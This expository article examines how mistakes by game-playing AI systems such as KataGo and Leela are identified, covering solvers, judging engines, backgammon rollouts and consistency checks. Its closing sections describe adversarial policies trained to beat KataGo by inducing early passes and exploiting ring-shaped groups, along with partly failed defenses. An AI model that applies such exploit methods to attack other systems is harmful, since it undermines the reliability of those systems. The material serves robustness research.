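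Deep search eventually corrected the chess mistakes on which Haque and colleagues tested it, but it did not always correct mistakes in Go. When Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. The fall could reflect only a few positions, since each of the 22 original problems accounts for 4.5 percentage points and KataGo's choices varied from run to run.

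That problem is the redrawn version of the large one, which has 29 separate areas and four winning moves. After about 1,600 visits, KataGo began to choose P9, which wins. With more visits, its estimate for P9 fell again, and it switched to C5, which loses. KataGo's estimates should have been close to 1 for winning moves and 0 for losing ones, but they were high for both, so small errors could determine which move it chose. Searching longer changed those errors but did not remove them.

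The solver analyzes each area separately, but KataGo searches the whole board, so it has to consider the many orders in which the players could move among the 29 areas. Even 100,000 visits cover very few of these orders. In a four-piece chess endgame, by contrast, a few thousand visits may be enough to reach a clear win.

KataGo also failed on an original problem in which only K1 wins. It rated every move it considered, including K1, below 40 percent. After 25,600 visits, it spent nearly all further visits on F11, a losing move. Someone who saw only the visit distribution might have taken it as a sign of high confidence in F11.

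### Small networks in Connect Four and Chomp

If a game is small enough, a solver can check every move from the beginning. Husna and Müller mention a 2002 study of the board game awari in which two of the best programs, previously thought almost perfect, chose a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time.

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested agents built like AlphaZero, AlphaGo's more general successor, on every legal position in tic-tac-toe. The agents learned to play optimally, but their value estimates remained poor for positions they had rarely or never visited. They sometimes predicted a loss very confidently when the position was a win.

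Kong, Ram and Yu trained similar agents on Connect Four and Chomp in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026). In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The first player can force a win by starting in the middle column.

The agents played 60 games against themselves. They chose one of the solver's best moves on 1,700 of 2,165 turns, or 78.5 percent, but every game included at least one move that was not among them. On average, the first such move came within the first two moves of the game. In 56 positions reached by random moves, the agents matched the solver only 58.9 percent of the time.

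In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to that corner. This leaves one row and one column of equal length, and the player can then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other side. The agent used this strategy in the games that Kong and colleagues present on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards.

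The agents did much worse on rectangular boards, where copying doesn't work. In theoretically won positions, they chose a winning move 60.9 percent of the time on a 9 by 10 board and 47.4 percent on a 10 by 11 board. They played none of the 60 games on either board perfectly, and every game began with a mistake.

These errors may occur partly because a mistake in self-play doesn't always lead to a loss. In the Connect Four games, a player in a lost position went on to win 14 percent of the time, because the opponent, using the same network, also made a mistake. If this happens during training, the network learns from a lost position as if it were a good one.

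Kong and colleagues then gave some agents the solver's best moves as extra training examples. On the 10 by 11 Chomp board, these agents played all 60 games perfectly but chose wrong moves in 6 of 35 randomly generated positions. In Connect Four, their match rate rose to 84.9 percent, but they still played no perfect games.

These were small research networks with little training. The Connect Four agents learned from 14,000 games of self-play and the Chomp agents from 7,000. We can infer little from their error rates about how often KataGo or Leela makes mistakes, and the researchers warn against generalizing beyond the two games.

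### How the choice of metric changes the count

A Connect Four move can differ from the solver's choice without being a mistake in the strict sense, because the solver gives faster wins higher scores. A move that wins immediately scores (43 − m) / 2, where m is the number of discs already on the board. Winning with 31 discs on the board scores 6, while winning two turns later, with 35, scores 4. A player who chooses the slower win keeps the win but fails to match the solver. A player in a lost position who loses sooner than necessary also fails to match the solver, without changing the result.

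Kong and colleagues publish the solver's scores for one complete game played by an agent without the extra training. We can count the agent's mistakes from these scores in three ways.

| What counts as a mistake | Mistakes | Moves considered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not matching the solver | 8 | 39 | 21% |
| Changing the result under perfect play | 5 | 39 | 13% |
| Changing the result, with lost positions left out | 5 | 26 | 19% |

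Three of the eight mismatches only made a win slower or a loss faster. The third row leaves out 13 turns on which the player was already in a lost position. We can't tell from one game how the 78.5 percent figure would change, but the true rate of result-preserving moves must be at least that high. The first player won, as it should with perfect play, even though the two sides made five result-changing mistakes.

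The Connect Four and Chomp percentages are not directly comparable. The Connect Four figure counts slower wins as failures and includes lost positions. For Chomp, the solver accepts every winning move and the researchers left out lost positions, so whenever an agent failed to match the solver, it gave up a win.

KataGo's results depend even more on the metric. In 345 positions from the simplified large problem, the strong network with 100 visits always found a winning move, but found the move with the best incentive only 73.8 percent of the time. In the perfect-games set, the figures were 97.6 and 85.0 percent. The moves that account for these differences, like starting at a single point in the second row of the corridor example, were not the best in general but were good enough to win in that position. Counting them as mistakes makes sense when testing whether KataGo has learned the relative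 value of endgame moves, but not when testing whether it wins.

The strict definition can also be too lenient, since it never counts aimless moves in a won chess position as mistakes if they preserve the theoretical win. Under the 50-move rule, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Haque and colleagues do not establish how often Leela would reach this limit. The rule also changes the value of some positions. The partial eight-piece table includes a win that takes 584 moves ignoring the rule, and *Tablebase revelations* calls it purely theoretical because of the rule. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains that the seven-piece tables use a distance measure that preserves the result under the rule.

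Results against a solver can be misleading too, because the solver plays only one reply at each turn. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tested a network with hand-derived weights in the endgame of king and rook against king. The network forced checkmate from 61.79 percent of positions against one optimal defender, but from only 8.66 percent against every possible defense. The optimal defender chose replies that would delay checkmate longest against perfect play, but other replies that should have lost sooner gave this network more trouble. KataGo's 109 wins in 120 games were also against a single opponent, so a different one might have beaten it more often.

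## How is a move judged where perfect play is unknown?

Exact solvers cover only small boards and certain endgames. Everywhere else, evaluators use a judging engine, a strong program that grades moves by its own estimates. Those estimates can be wrong, especially about atypical moves.

### From two estimates to a verdict

To judge a move in Go, an engine searches the positions before and after it and estimates the final score from each. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, call the difference between the two estimates the effect of the move. If the engine estimates that Black is 4 points ahead before Black's move and 2.5 points ahead afterward, the effect is −1.5, so the move has a point loss of 1.5. The move counts as an error if the evaluator's threshold is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points.

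The effect can also be positive. No move can improve a position's value under perfect play, so an apparent gain means that at least one of the two estimates was wrong.

Many analysis programs subtract estimated chances of winning instead of points. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen prefer points because a one-point loss might lower the chance of winning by 5 percentage points early in a game and by 50 near the end. In their example, Black starts with several extra stones, and small mistakes may steadily shrink Black's lead. Black's chance of winning can stay above 90 percent until the lead reaches zero, then collapse. Someone who looked only at the chance of winning would blame the last small mistake, which was no worse than the others.

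The average effect over a whole game gives a rough measure of skill. In an online game between two strong human players, it was about −0.65 points per move for each player. In another, where Egri-Nagy and Törmänen suspected both players of consulting an engine, the averages were −0.25 and −0.20. Averages and error counts can rank players differently. With a 3-point threshold for errors, a player who loses 1 point on each of twenty moves loses 20 points without making an error, while a player who loses 4 points once has made one error.

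Estimates of the score and of the winner can favor different sides. Fairbairn (2019), in the forum thread *AI verdict on Jowa*, describes a nineteenth-century game in which the Chinese engine Golaxy gave Black a 61.1 percent chance of winning but put White 0.2 points ahead. Another contributor explains that the score estimate is an average over plausible outcomes. Suppose Black has a large group that survives 60 percent of the time, and Black wins by 3 points if it survives but loses by 5 if it dies. Black is the favorite, but White is ahead by 0.2 points on average. In such a position, a move can improve one estimate while worsening the other.

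The verdict also depends on how long the engine searches. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen compared the top choices of KataGo's policy and its search in four complete games. With the strongest network they tested, the two matched in only 58 to 64 percent of positions. Some mismatches were probably between equally good moves, but an engine that barely searched would often recommend a different move from one that searched longer. More search usually improves the verdict, although it led KataGo to choose losing moves in some endgame puzzles.

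### Playing the position out

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers in opposite directions around a board. Deep searches are impractical because each turn offers several hundred combinations of roll and move, so analysts judge moves with a method called a rollout, which Tesauro (1995) describes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. A program sets up the position after each candidate move and plays it to the end several thousand times with different dice. The best move is the one with the highest equity, which is the average number of points won per game. The seriousness of any other move is measured by how much less equity it has than the best move.

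A rollout is a form of random sampling, as Tesauro and Galperin point out, so its result has a margin of error. Most games end with one side winning 1 or 2 points, and the results have a standard deviation of about 1.4. If a program plays 5,000 games for each of two moves, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 0.03 points. A rollout of that size can detect a difference of a tenth of a point, but not one of a few thousandths. Modern rollouts reduce the error by using more games and statistical techniques.

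Tesauro's own program, TD-Gammon, learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself, and some of its moves surprised experts. Tesauro discusses a position from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, in which Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four. Three world-class commentators approved of Sylvester's play. TD-Gammon chose instead to use half of the roll to advance two checkers at the back, a move players would traditionally have rejected. In a long rollout, its choice came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, and most experts accepted it as correct.

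TD-Gammon also changed how experts played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. Nearly all experts had used the 1 to slot, placing a lone checker on a valuable point and hoping to cover it next turn. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost checkers higher, and a rollout published in 1992 supported this. After a few top players tried the split and did well in tournaments, slotting virtually disappeared.

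But TD-Gammon had done the rollout itself. Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, recalls that some top players were not convinced. When the opponent hits a slotted checker, a back game becomes more likely. In a back game, a player who is far behind holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a chance to hit. The early programs played back games badly, so their rollouts may have made slotting look worse than it was. A contributor to *Opening Rolls* gives the same warning.

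Robertie reports that the value of slotting rose for all three rolls as programs got better at back games.

| Opening roll | Experts in the 1980s | TD-Gammon's 1992 rollout | Later programs, by 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Slot | Split | Slot |
| 4-1 | Slot | Split | Split |
| 5-1 | Slot | Split | Split, by a slight margin |

The differences are very small. *How to Play the Opening Rolls* (Keith, 2006) presents GNU Backgammon rollouts in which slotting with 2-1 has an equity of 0.0088 and splitting 0.0045. With 4-1, splitting leads by 0.0087. Robertie calls that margin substantial, but Keith notes that it has been shrinking and thinks slotting may eventually overtake splitting there too. According to NextGammon's *Lesson 5*, a more recent program, eXtreme Gammon, also slots with 2-1.

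Extra games in a rollout reduce the noise from the dice, but a program that plays back games badly does so in all of them. Running more games in 1992 would therefore not have removed a bias against slotting. For this reason, Keith warns that a rollout shows only which move works best when the computer plays itself.

Tesauro's account of TD-Gammon's strength helps explain when such a bias matters. The program's equity estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, yet it could choose correctly between moves that differed by much less. The moves usually led to similar positions, so the errors were about the same size and direction and canceled out. The errors should cancel less between slotting and splitting, which lead to different kinds of game. The same problem could affect atypical moves in Go, which often lead to positions unlike those after the usual move.

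### Errors in games that are already decided

A judging engine can estimate the score accurately and still give a misleading count of mistakes. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 recent games between human professionals with 200 from computer Go tournaments. KataGo evaluated each position with 1,000 visits, and a move counted as an error if it lost more than 3.0 points compared with KataGo's choice. By this measure, the programs made errors on 21.0 percent of their moves and the professionals on 5.0 percent. Late in the game, the programs' error rate rose above 25 to 30 percent.

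Cerioli and colleagues give two reasons for this. Programs that are almost certain to win play slack moves. Programs that are losing often play on when a professional would resign, making hopeless invasions of the opponent's territory, and the stones they lose there add to the error count.

Suppose a program that is 40 points ahead loses 4 points by making a safe group even safer. Its opponent then loses 4 points on an invasion that has a one in a hundred chance of working. The first program is still winning, and the second is no worse off if it counts a loss by 40 points as no worse than a loss by 36. Both moves exceed the 3-point threshold, but only because the threshold measures points and the programs are designed to win.

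The researchers then followed each game only until one side's estimated chance of winning passed 90 percent. The programs' error rate fell to 2.1 percent, while the professionals' was 4.4 percent. The programs' rate went from four times the professionals' to less than half of it, although the engine and the threshold for an error were the same.

The new comparison isn't entirely fair either. The tournament programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, and their games became one-sided much earlier than the professionals' games. Because the count stops once a game is one-sided, it omits any real mistakes a weak program made after falling behind. It probably also includes a larger share of opening moves for the programs, and even the professionals' error rate was close to zero in the first 40 moves, compared with nearly 15 percent late in the game. The programs' rate stayed low at later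 stages, but it came from far fewer games. Cerioli and colleagues also acknowledge that KataGo may favor programs built like itself, although it did not play in the games they studied.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen treat slack moves as possible evidence of cheating. In one online game against a professional, White made almost no mistakes until move 86, when his chance of winning reached 98 percent. He then gave away points without endangering the win. They concluded that he was probably consulting an engine, though they had no proof. A raw count of errors would have included those later moves and made White look weaker.

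An engine can also misjudge a game played under different rules from those it was trained on. Fairbairn points out that most engines trained with 7.5 points of compensation for White, which makes them unreliable for judging historical games played without it. If Black was 5 points ahead in such a game, the engine would score Black as 2.5 points behind. It might then rate a risky move above the safe one that a leading player should prefer.

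### How many flagged moves are mistakes?

Even with the right standard, a judge will flag some sound moves. Suppose a strong system makes mistakes on 2 percent of its moves, and the judge flags 90 percent of the mistakes and 5 percent of the sound moves. In 10,000 moves, the system makes 200 mistakes, and the judge flags 180 of them. The judge also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound moves. Only 180 of the 670 flagged moves, or 27 percent, are mistakes.

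In general, the share of flagged moves that are mistakes is

b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of all moves that are mistakes, t is the share of mistakes that the judge flags, and f is the share of sound moves that it flags.

If the judge is less reliable about atypical moves, a smaller share of the atypical moves it flags are mistakes. If it wrongly flags 20 percent of sound atypical moves and the other figures stay the same, it flags 1,960 sound moves for every 180 mistakes, so only about 8 percent of flagged atypical moves are mistakes.

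This assumes that the system's atypical moves are mistakes no more often than its other moves. If 10 percent of the atypical moves were mistakes, the figure would be 33 percent. For a beginner whose atypical moves are mistakes half the time, it would be 82 percent. A flag from the same judge is therefore strong evidence against a beginner's move but weak evidence against a very strong program's move.

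A higher threshold reduces the number of false alarms. In the close positions that Cerioli and colleagues studied, KataGo flagged only 2.1 percent of the programs' moves, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 2 percent of the sound ones, well below the 5 percent in the example. But the study doesn't show how many of the flagged moves were real mistakes, or how many mistakes went unflagged because they lost less than 3 points.

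A second judge can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the original figures, two such judges would both flag 162 of the 200 mistakes but only about 25 of the sound moves, so 87 percent of the moves they both flagged would be mistakes. If the second judge always agreed with the first, that figure would stay at 27 percent.

### Blind spots that judge and player share

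Two engines that learned in the same way are likely to make some of the same errors. Bill Spight, another contributor to *AI verdict on Jowa*, explains that a program trained by self-play faces an opponent almost identical to itself. If both sides wrongly rate a move as bad, neither plays it, so training gives them little chance to correct the error. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that still works when it plays itself. Researchers had already seen such problems in checkers and Go.

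If the judge and the player misevaluate the same kinds of positions, the judge may rate the player's mistakes as good moves and mark down sound moves that both would overlook. Testing the player against more copies of the same engine won't reveal the problem.

To grade a move that an engine didn't list as a candidate, an evaluator should play it on the board and have the engine search from there. This gets around some blind spots easily. Fairbairn mentions several cases in which an engine left a move off its list, but its estimated chance of winning barely changed when someone played the move. Spight adds that the new move is sometimes better than the engine's first choice. The search may have given the move few or no visits, as when Leela Zero overlooked Lee Sedol's move 78, so a move's absence from the list doesn't show that it is bad.

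This doesn't help if the engine also misjudges the resulting position. The trading firm Jane Street, where KataGo's early development took place, describes an extreme case, Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. The problem may be the hardest ever composed for Go, with unusual shapes and huge fights in which a single liberty can decide the result. Earlier programs of every kind, including KataGo, almost completely misjudged it, so agreement among them would have been very weak evidence that a move was correct.

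KataGo then trained for a week on 28 processors, with about 70 percent of its practice games starting from the problem or from positions that could follow it. It rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo's analysis had White winning by 1 or 2. Early human study seemed to support the new moves, but nobody has proved the result, and the specially trained network still misjudged some variations badly.

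The KataGo project uses another method to find blind spots in its opening books, which analyze the early moves on small boards. For each position it expands, KataGo searches with all the moves already in the book banned and adds the best remaining move. It then runs a quicker search with that move banned too. The bans force it to examine moves that a normal search would barely explore.

In February 2026, an update made the 9×9 books about 70 percent larger and changed the verdicts on various lines several moves into the game, from a draw to a win or loss, or the other way around. An evaluator using the previous edition, from November 2024, could have called a losing move sound or a drawing move a mistake. On the 8×8 board, KataGo rated one line as even after millions of visits, but deeper analysis showed that it was lost.

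The main lines of the 7×7 books hardly changed as the books grew to fifty times their earlier size, which is encouraging. But a verdict can also stay the same because everyone has overlooked the same move. According to KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021), human analysts long agreed that perfect play on this board gave Black a 9-point win under Japanese rules. In 2020, analysis with KataGo revealed a cut for White that they had missed, and the margin now appears to be 8 points.

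The books also show how uncertain some verdicts are. They use compensation that allows draws, so each position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. An estimated chance of winning near 100, 50 or 0 percent could match one of those results, but an estimate of 70 percent means the engine hasn't determined which is correct. On the 9×9 board, such estimates appear as early as the second move.

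### When engines disagree

Fairbairn compared Golaxy's analysis with that of an engine he ran in the program Lizzie. Each engine often failed to list a move that the other preferred. On a couple of crucial occasions, Golaxy found a killer move within a variation that the other engine had missed.

An evaluator can investigate disagreements like these. The simplest test is to play each engine's chosen move and have the other engine search from there. If an engine now rates the other's move at least as highly as its own, its first search probably missed that move. If the engines still evaluate the resulting position differently, the evaluator can follow the critical variations until one of the estimates changes. Both engines may still be wrong, since both searches may miss something further on.

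Some disagreements between engines reveal little about the move. The engines may assume different compensation, or one may estimate the score and the other the chance of winning. One may have searched the move too briefly. In 2019 Spight considered an estimate unreliable if it rested on only 1,000 visits to the move. The engines may also prefer different moves that are equally good.

A disagreement between engines is most informative when they have different weaknesses and we know which weakness matters in the position. Backgammon programs disagreed about slotting, but they rated it more highly as they became better at back games. This gave players a reason to trust the later programs about slotting, beyond their greater overall strength. Disagreements can also show which positions deserve a closer look. *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* identifies the positions in a backgammon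 book on which two programs disagree most and gives rollouts for them.

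## Can mistakes be found without knowing the right answer?

If a judging engine rates a position as better for Black after Black's move than before it, we know that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, even if we don't know who is winning. Consistency checks apply this reasoning more generally, by testing whether a system gives answers to related questions that can't all be true.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe the general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The evaluator picks a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever the questions satisfy P, their true answers must satisfy Q. If the system's answers to such questions violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

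Suppose a forecaster gave Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup and a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win the cup without surviving the group stage, so at least one of these forecasts was wrong. The evaluator doesn't need to know Argentina's real chances to see this, but does need to be certain how they are related. The rules of chess provide several such relations.

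### Four checks on a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero with searches of 400 visits, which is enough for superhuman play. Leela's estimates run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each check makes a change that should not affect the position's value.

| Check | Change | Positions | Estimates differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
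| Recommended move | Play the move Leela rates best | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Turning a chessboard on its side makes no difference unless there are pawns, which move in only one direction, or a king that can still castle, so the first check uses positions without either. The recommended-move check works because an engine's estimate for a position is its estimate for the best move in that position. Estimates can change slightly as the end of the game gets closer, so Fluri and colleagues ignore very small differences.

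Although the percentages are low, a rotation or reflection shifted the estimate by more than a quarter of the whole scale in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09 percent). The table doesn't show that Leela has more trouble with rotations than with forced moves, because the rotated positions were random arrangements of eight pieces, while the others came from the middle of master games. The researchers also applied seven transformations to each random position and recorded the largest difference, which made finding an error more likely.

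In one of the master games, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0 percent. The move had given White an opportunity to checkmate.

More search makes Leela more consistent, but slowly. With a single visit, its estimate changed by more than 0.1 after the recommended move in 32.9 percent of positions. Changes this large occurred in 2.6 percent of positions with 400 visits and 0.5 percent with 3,200, so each doubling between 400 and 3,200 visits removed roughly 40 percent of the remaining cases on average.

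Random sampling also misses many of the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues wrote a program that starts with 1,000 random positions, keeps those where a rotation changes Leela's estimate most, then combines and alters them to produce new ones. With 1,600 visits, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01 percent of positions, while the program found them in 0.08 to 0.2 percent over three runs.

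### From a wrong estimate to a wrong move

Suppose an engine rates a position at 0.7 and its mirror image at 0.1. If both have the same true value v, the errors |0.7 − v| and |0.1 − v| add up to at least 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.3 or more. This check can't be used to determine which estimate is wrong, or whether both are. For example, if v is 0.7, only the second estimate is wrong, by 0.6, but if v is 0.4, both are off by 0.3.

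This treats v as an expected score, which can be any number on the scale. Under perfect play v can only be −1, 0 or 1, so one of the estimates is off by at least 0.7. But by that standard every estimate between those values is wrong, and we wouldn't need a consistency check to find an error.

TD-Gammon's estimates were often inaccurate, but it could still choose the right move. An error in the estimates matters only if it changes how the system ranks the moves.

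| | Estimate for move A | Estimate for move B | Engine plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original board | 0.7 | 0.5 | A |
| Mirrored board, if both estimates fall | 0.1 | −0.1 | A |
| Mirrored board, if only A's estimate falls | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |

In the second row, the engine's estimates are badly inconsistent, but it chooses the same move on both boards. In the third row, it plays A on one board and B on the other. Even this doesn't prove that it made a mistake, since both moves may win. If only one of them wins, the engine has chosen wrongly on one of the boards.

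The recommended-move check comes closest to judging a move because it tests what happens after one. In the rook example, White could checkmate, so the 68 percent was the wrong estimate. Fluri and colleagues call the move a blunder, but under the strict definition it is one only if Black also had a better move.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues used the same method on questions about the future, which nobody could yet answer. They put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to the March 2023 versions of the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

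| Check | What must hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A forecast sprint record for 2040 is no slower than the one for 2025 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

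The last row looks worse than it is. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 counts as strong. For negation and paraphrasing, the probabilities have to be off by more than 20 percentage points to count as strong.

The models' answers vary a little even when a question is repeated word for word. To measure this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times. About 6 percent of these tests produced strong violations, compared with about 30 percent for the paraphrases, so randomness explains only a small part of the inconsistency.

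The models were also told to work out the opposite question before answering. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell to 2.9 percent, but its paraphrasing violations rose to 17.3 percent. This is slight evidence that a system can get better at one check without becoming more consistent in general.

For the bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects. They made ten altered versions of each record, five with fewer or less serious crimes and five with more or worse ones. An additional crime should not make a suspect more likely to get bail, even if people disagree about whether that suspect should get it. The model's answers broke this rule for 78 suspects, or 5 percent. Only 10 of the 78 cases were reversals between yes and no, and the rest involved an answer of "undecided".

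Fluri and colleagues first needed a rule that was certain to hold, so they asked whether a suspect should get bail, whereas earlier studies had asked whether he would offend again. They reasoned that one more crime might, in some unlikely case, lower the chance of another offense. A model that lowered its forecast in that case would have been right, but the check would have counted the forecast as an error.

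In another legal test, researchers rephrased one fact in each of 500 human rights cases and gave the cases to a model trained to predict violations. Rephrasing a random fact seldom changed the prediction. When they rephrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. As in chess, the result depended heavily on which inputs the researchers chose to test.

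### Consistently wrong

Passing a consistency check isn't by itself evidence of skill, because a useless system can pass. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question passes the negation, paraphrasing and Bayes checks perfectly, and a chess engine that rates every position as 0 passes all four chess checks.

Real systems show a milder version of this. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish with its neural network and with an older evaluation function that experts wrote by hand. When both versions search the same number of positions, the neural version wins a large majority of their games. But its estimate changed by more than 0.1 after its own recommended move in 15.8 percent of positions, compared with 13.5 percent for the older version. The older version was much less consistent under board transformations, so neither was more consistent overall. The researchers also note that an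 engine can "fail consistently", meaning that its evaluations can agree with each other and still be wrong.

The evidence from language models is similar. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites an earlier study that found little or no correlation between how consistently models answered paraphrased questions and how often they were right. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), since updated with newer models, tests models on pairs of statements about a picture, where one statement negates the other. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which were among the best performers, contradicted themselves on fewer than 10 percent of these pairs. Gemini-2.5-Pro did so on up to 87 percent, although its overall score was close to the best.

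Another model in that test, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, gave the same answer whatever the picture showed. It would have passed a paraphrasing check, but it failed the negation check on every pair. An evaluator who uses several kinds of checks can therefore catch more kinds of consistent error, though never all of them.

Comparing two systems has the same limit. Suppose two engines judge who is winning in 100 Go positions and disagree about 10. Since there are no draws, exactly one engine is wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of them is wrong about five or more positions. But both may be wrong about any of the 90 positions they agree on. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) makes the general point that without an answer key, we can prove that claims about experts' grades are inconsistent, but we can't prove that the experts' decisions are correct.

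A network that always overrates ring-shaped groups in Go makes a consistent error, because it still overrates the ring when the board is rotated. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that KataGo by default averages its move probabilities over rotated and reflected boards. This averaging makes a network's output more consistent under rotation, but it can't remove an error that is the same on every version of the board.

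Even a large sample can miss failures on rare kinds of position. In the mirroring check, Fluri and colleagues found no difference above 0.75 in 400,000 positions. By a common statistical rule, if no failures occur in n random cases, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is about 1 in 130,000. But this bound applies only to positions like those in the sample. Testers have to search deliberately for failures on kinds of position that almost never arise in normal games.

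### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Wang and colleagues searched for such positions by training an opponent, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the network's output for any position, but it couldn't see the weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The game then ended, and scoring rules made for computer play gave KataGo no points for an area that still contained some of the adversary's stones. Human players would normally agree to remove dead stones before counting. The pass was a mistake under the rules KataGo was set up to use, but might have been harmless under others. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

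The second adversary exploited a weakness that doesn't depend on scoring rules. KataGo misjudges whether an opponent can capture certain large ring-shaped groups. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which would take a powerful home computer over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

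KataGo's losses to the adversary show that it made avoidable errors, because amateurs can beat the same adversary. The adversary wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. A loss doesn't normally show that a player made an avoidable error, since the opponent may simply have been better.

An amateur can also see the mistake by counting the liberties on the board. Its decisive consequences are only a few moves away, unlike those of AlphaGo's move 37, and they follow from the rules. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture, later than an amateur could see the danger.

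The amateur can also name a better move, which is necessary for calling a move a mistake. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) explains that KataGo could capture the adversary's stones inside the ring, which have few liberties and no way to escape, before losing the ring itself. According to the paper, an amateur would find a correct defense virtually every time.

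Tseng and colleagues base a general standard on this comparison. They imagine an observer who knows everything and can hand control to a person of ordinary skill at any point. A system is "human-robust" if the observer can't find a point where the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The person doesn't have to be better than the system overall, so an amateur who would lose every ordinary game to KataGo can still show that it made a mistake with the ring.

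KataGo's 99 percent estimate is wrong from early on as a prediction of how the game will end, but it could be right for much longer as an estimate of the result under perfect play, because KataGo can still win by saving the ring. In that case, KataGo makes its decisive mistake when it passes up its last chance to save the ring. As in AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee, the estimate may fall too late to identify that move.

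Other engines share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against another strong program, ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the adversary's games and used its strategy, without computer help, to beat KataGo and Leela Zero playing at 100,000 visits per move. So neither engine would be a reliable check on how the other handles rings.

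### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, a new network using only 32 visits could beat the original adversary, winning all 50 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of its games against a network using 4,096 visits.

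Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses. First, they trained KataGo through nine rounds against a series of adversaries, each of which had learned to beat the previous version of KataGo. Second, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, instead of the convolutional network that most Go programs use. Convolutional networks build up their analysis of the board from small neighborhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

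The table gives results for an adversary trained against each defended network.

| Defense | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (KataGo, May 2024) | 4,096 | 75% |
| Ring positions in training (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

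All of these adversaries still used rings. The rings varied, but Tseng and colleagues say the variations make little difference to a human defender. The transformer has the same weakness, so convolutional networks can't be the whole cause. The researchers suspect self-play, which can leave blind spots uncorrected.

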